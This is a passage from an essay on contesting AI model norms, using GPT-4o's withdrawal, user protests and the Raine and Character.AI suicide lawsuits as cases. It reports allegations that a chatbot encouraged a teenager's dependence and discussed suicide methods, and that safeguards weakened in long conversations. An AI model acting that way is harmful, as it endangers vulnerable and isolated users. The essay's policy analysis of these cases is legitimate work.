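While researchers refined panels, users and bereaved families contested the behaviour of actual models. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm, encouraging manner, and some said losing it was like losing a friend. Users complained online, demanded its return and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them.

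On 26 August Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They alleged that the model had encouraged his dependence on it and discussed suicide methods with him. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over deaths by suicide. The plaintiffs in these cases complained of much the same qualities that other users had fought to keep. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death.

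OpenAI did change its products after the first lawsuit. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long conversation, introduced parental controls in September 2025, and began passing sensitive conversations to models it thought would handle them more carefully. Users of GPT-4o then protested being switched to another model without their consent. In February 2026 OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, again over their objections.

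Something similar happened at Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A year later, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and legislators were pressing both companies by then, so the families weren't solely responsible for the changes, but several of the parents had also testified before Congress.

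The dispute shows how little a random panel would have been able to report. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users, each figure came to more than a million people. A random panel of 1,000 users would have included one or two from each category on average, and the chance of its including nobody from a given one was

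0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22,

or 22%. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. They knew far more about suicide than a random panel would, but weren't themselves the people whose conversations the company was changing.

OpenAI justified the final withdrawal of GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Like a survey result, this figure measures how many people would be affected, but not how much the model mattered to them, which they had made clear by protesting.

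The protests can't settle which side was right. Attached users had lost something they valued, and the families had lost their children. Each group could truthfully say that OpenAI's decisions had harmed it and that it had little power over those decisions, so the evidence from their protests conflicts. Still, an adult who wanted GPT-4o back could accept parental controls, and a parent who wanted protection for teenagers needn't object to a warm manner with adults. But an isolated adult who feels close to a chatbot may be at risk from the same warmth that he values, and it may be impossible to tell from his own account whether he is.

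Users could describe for themselves what GPT-4o had meant to them and what they missed, while the families of people who had died had to rely on memories and saved conversations.

### A right to an answer

A standing right to contest a panel's result would oblige the developer to reply to people who think the result is wrong, which none of the panel designs does. Anyone affected by a model's rules could file an objection, the developer would have to give its reasons by a fixed date, and an independent reviewer could order it to reconsider. People could still use this right after the panel had finished, when they had seen how a norm worked in practice. It would also help groups so small that no sample had included them.

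The Raines had to go to court to get something like this. A lawsuit requires a company to respond to specific allegations and can force it to hand over internal documents. But lawsuits are expensive and slow, and somebody usually has to suffer a serious injury first. Courts also ask whether a company broke the law, which leaves out most complaints about a model's values. A Hmong user who thought a chatbot had misrepresented her family's beliefs about illness would have little to sue over.

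A cheaper procedure would have its own problems. Well-organised groups, including those that want to keep an advantage, would file the most objections, so the number of objections should not decide the outcome. People who expect nobody to listen, like Lia Lee's father, might not object. And a company could meet its deadlines with polite letters that changed nothing, unless the independent body could overrule it.

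California has created a narrow right of this kind. A law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. It covers only the dangers that legislators had heard about, partly from bereaved parents, and gives no comparable claim to a user who misses GPT-4o.
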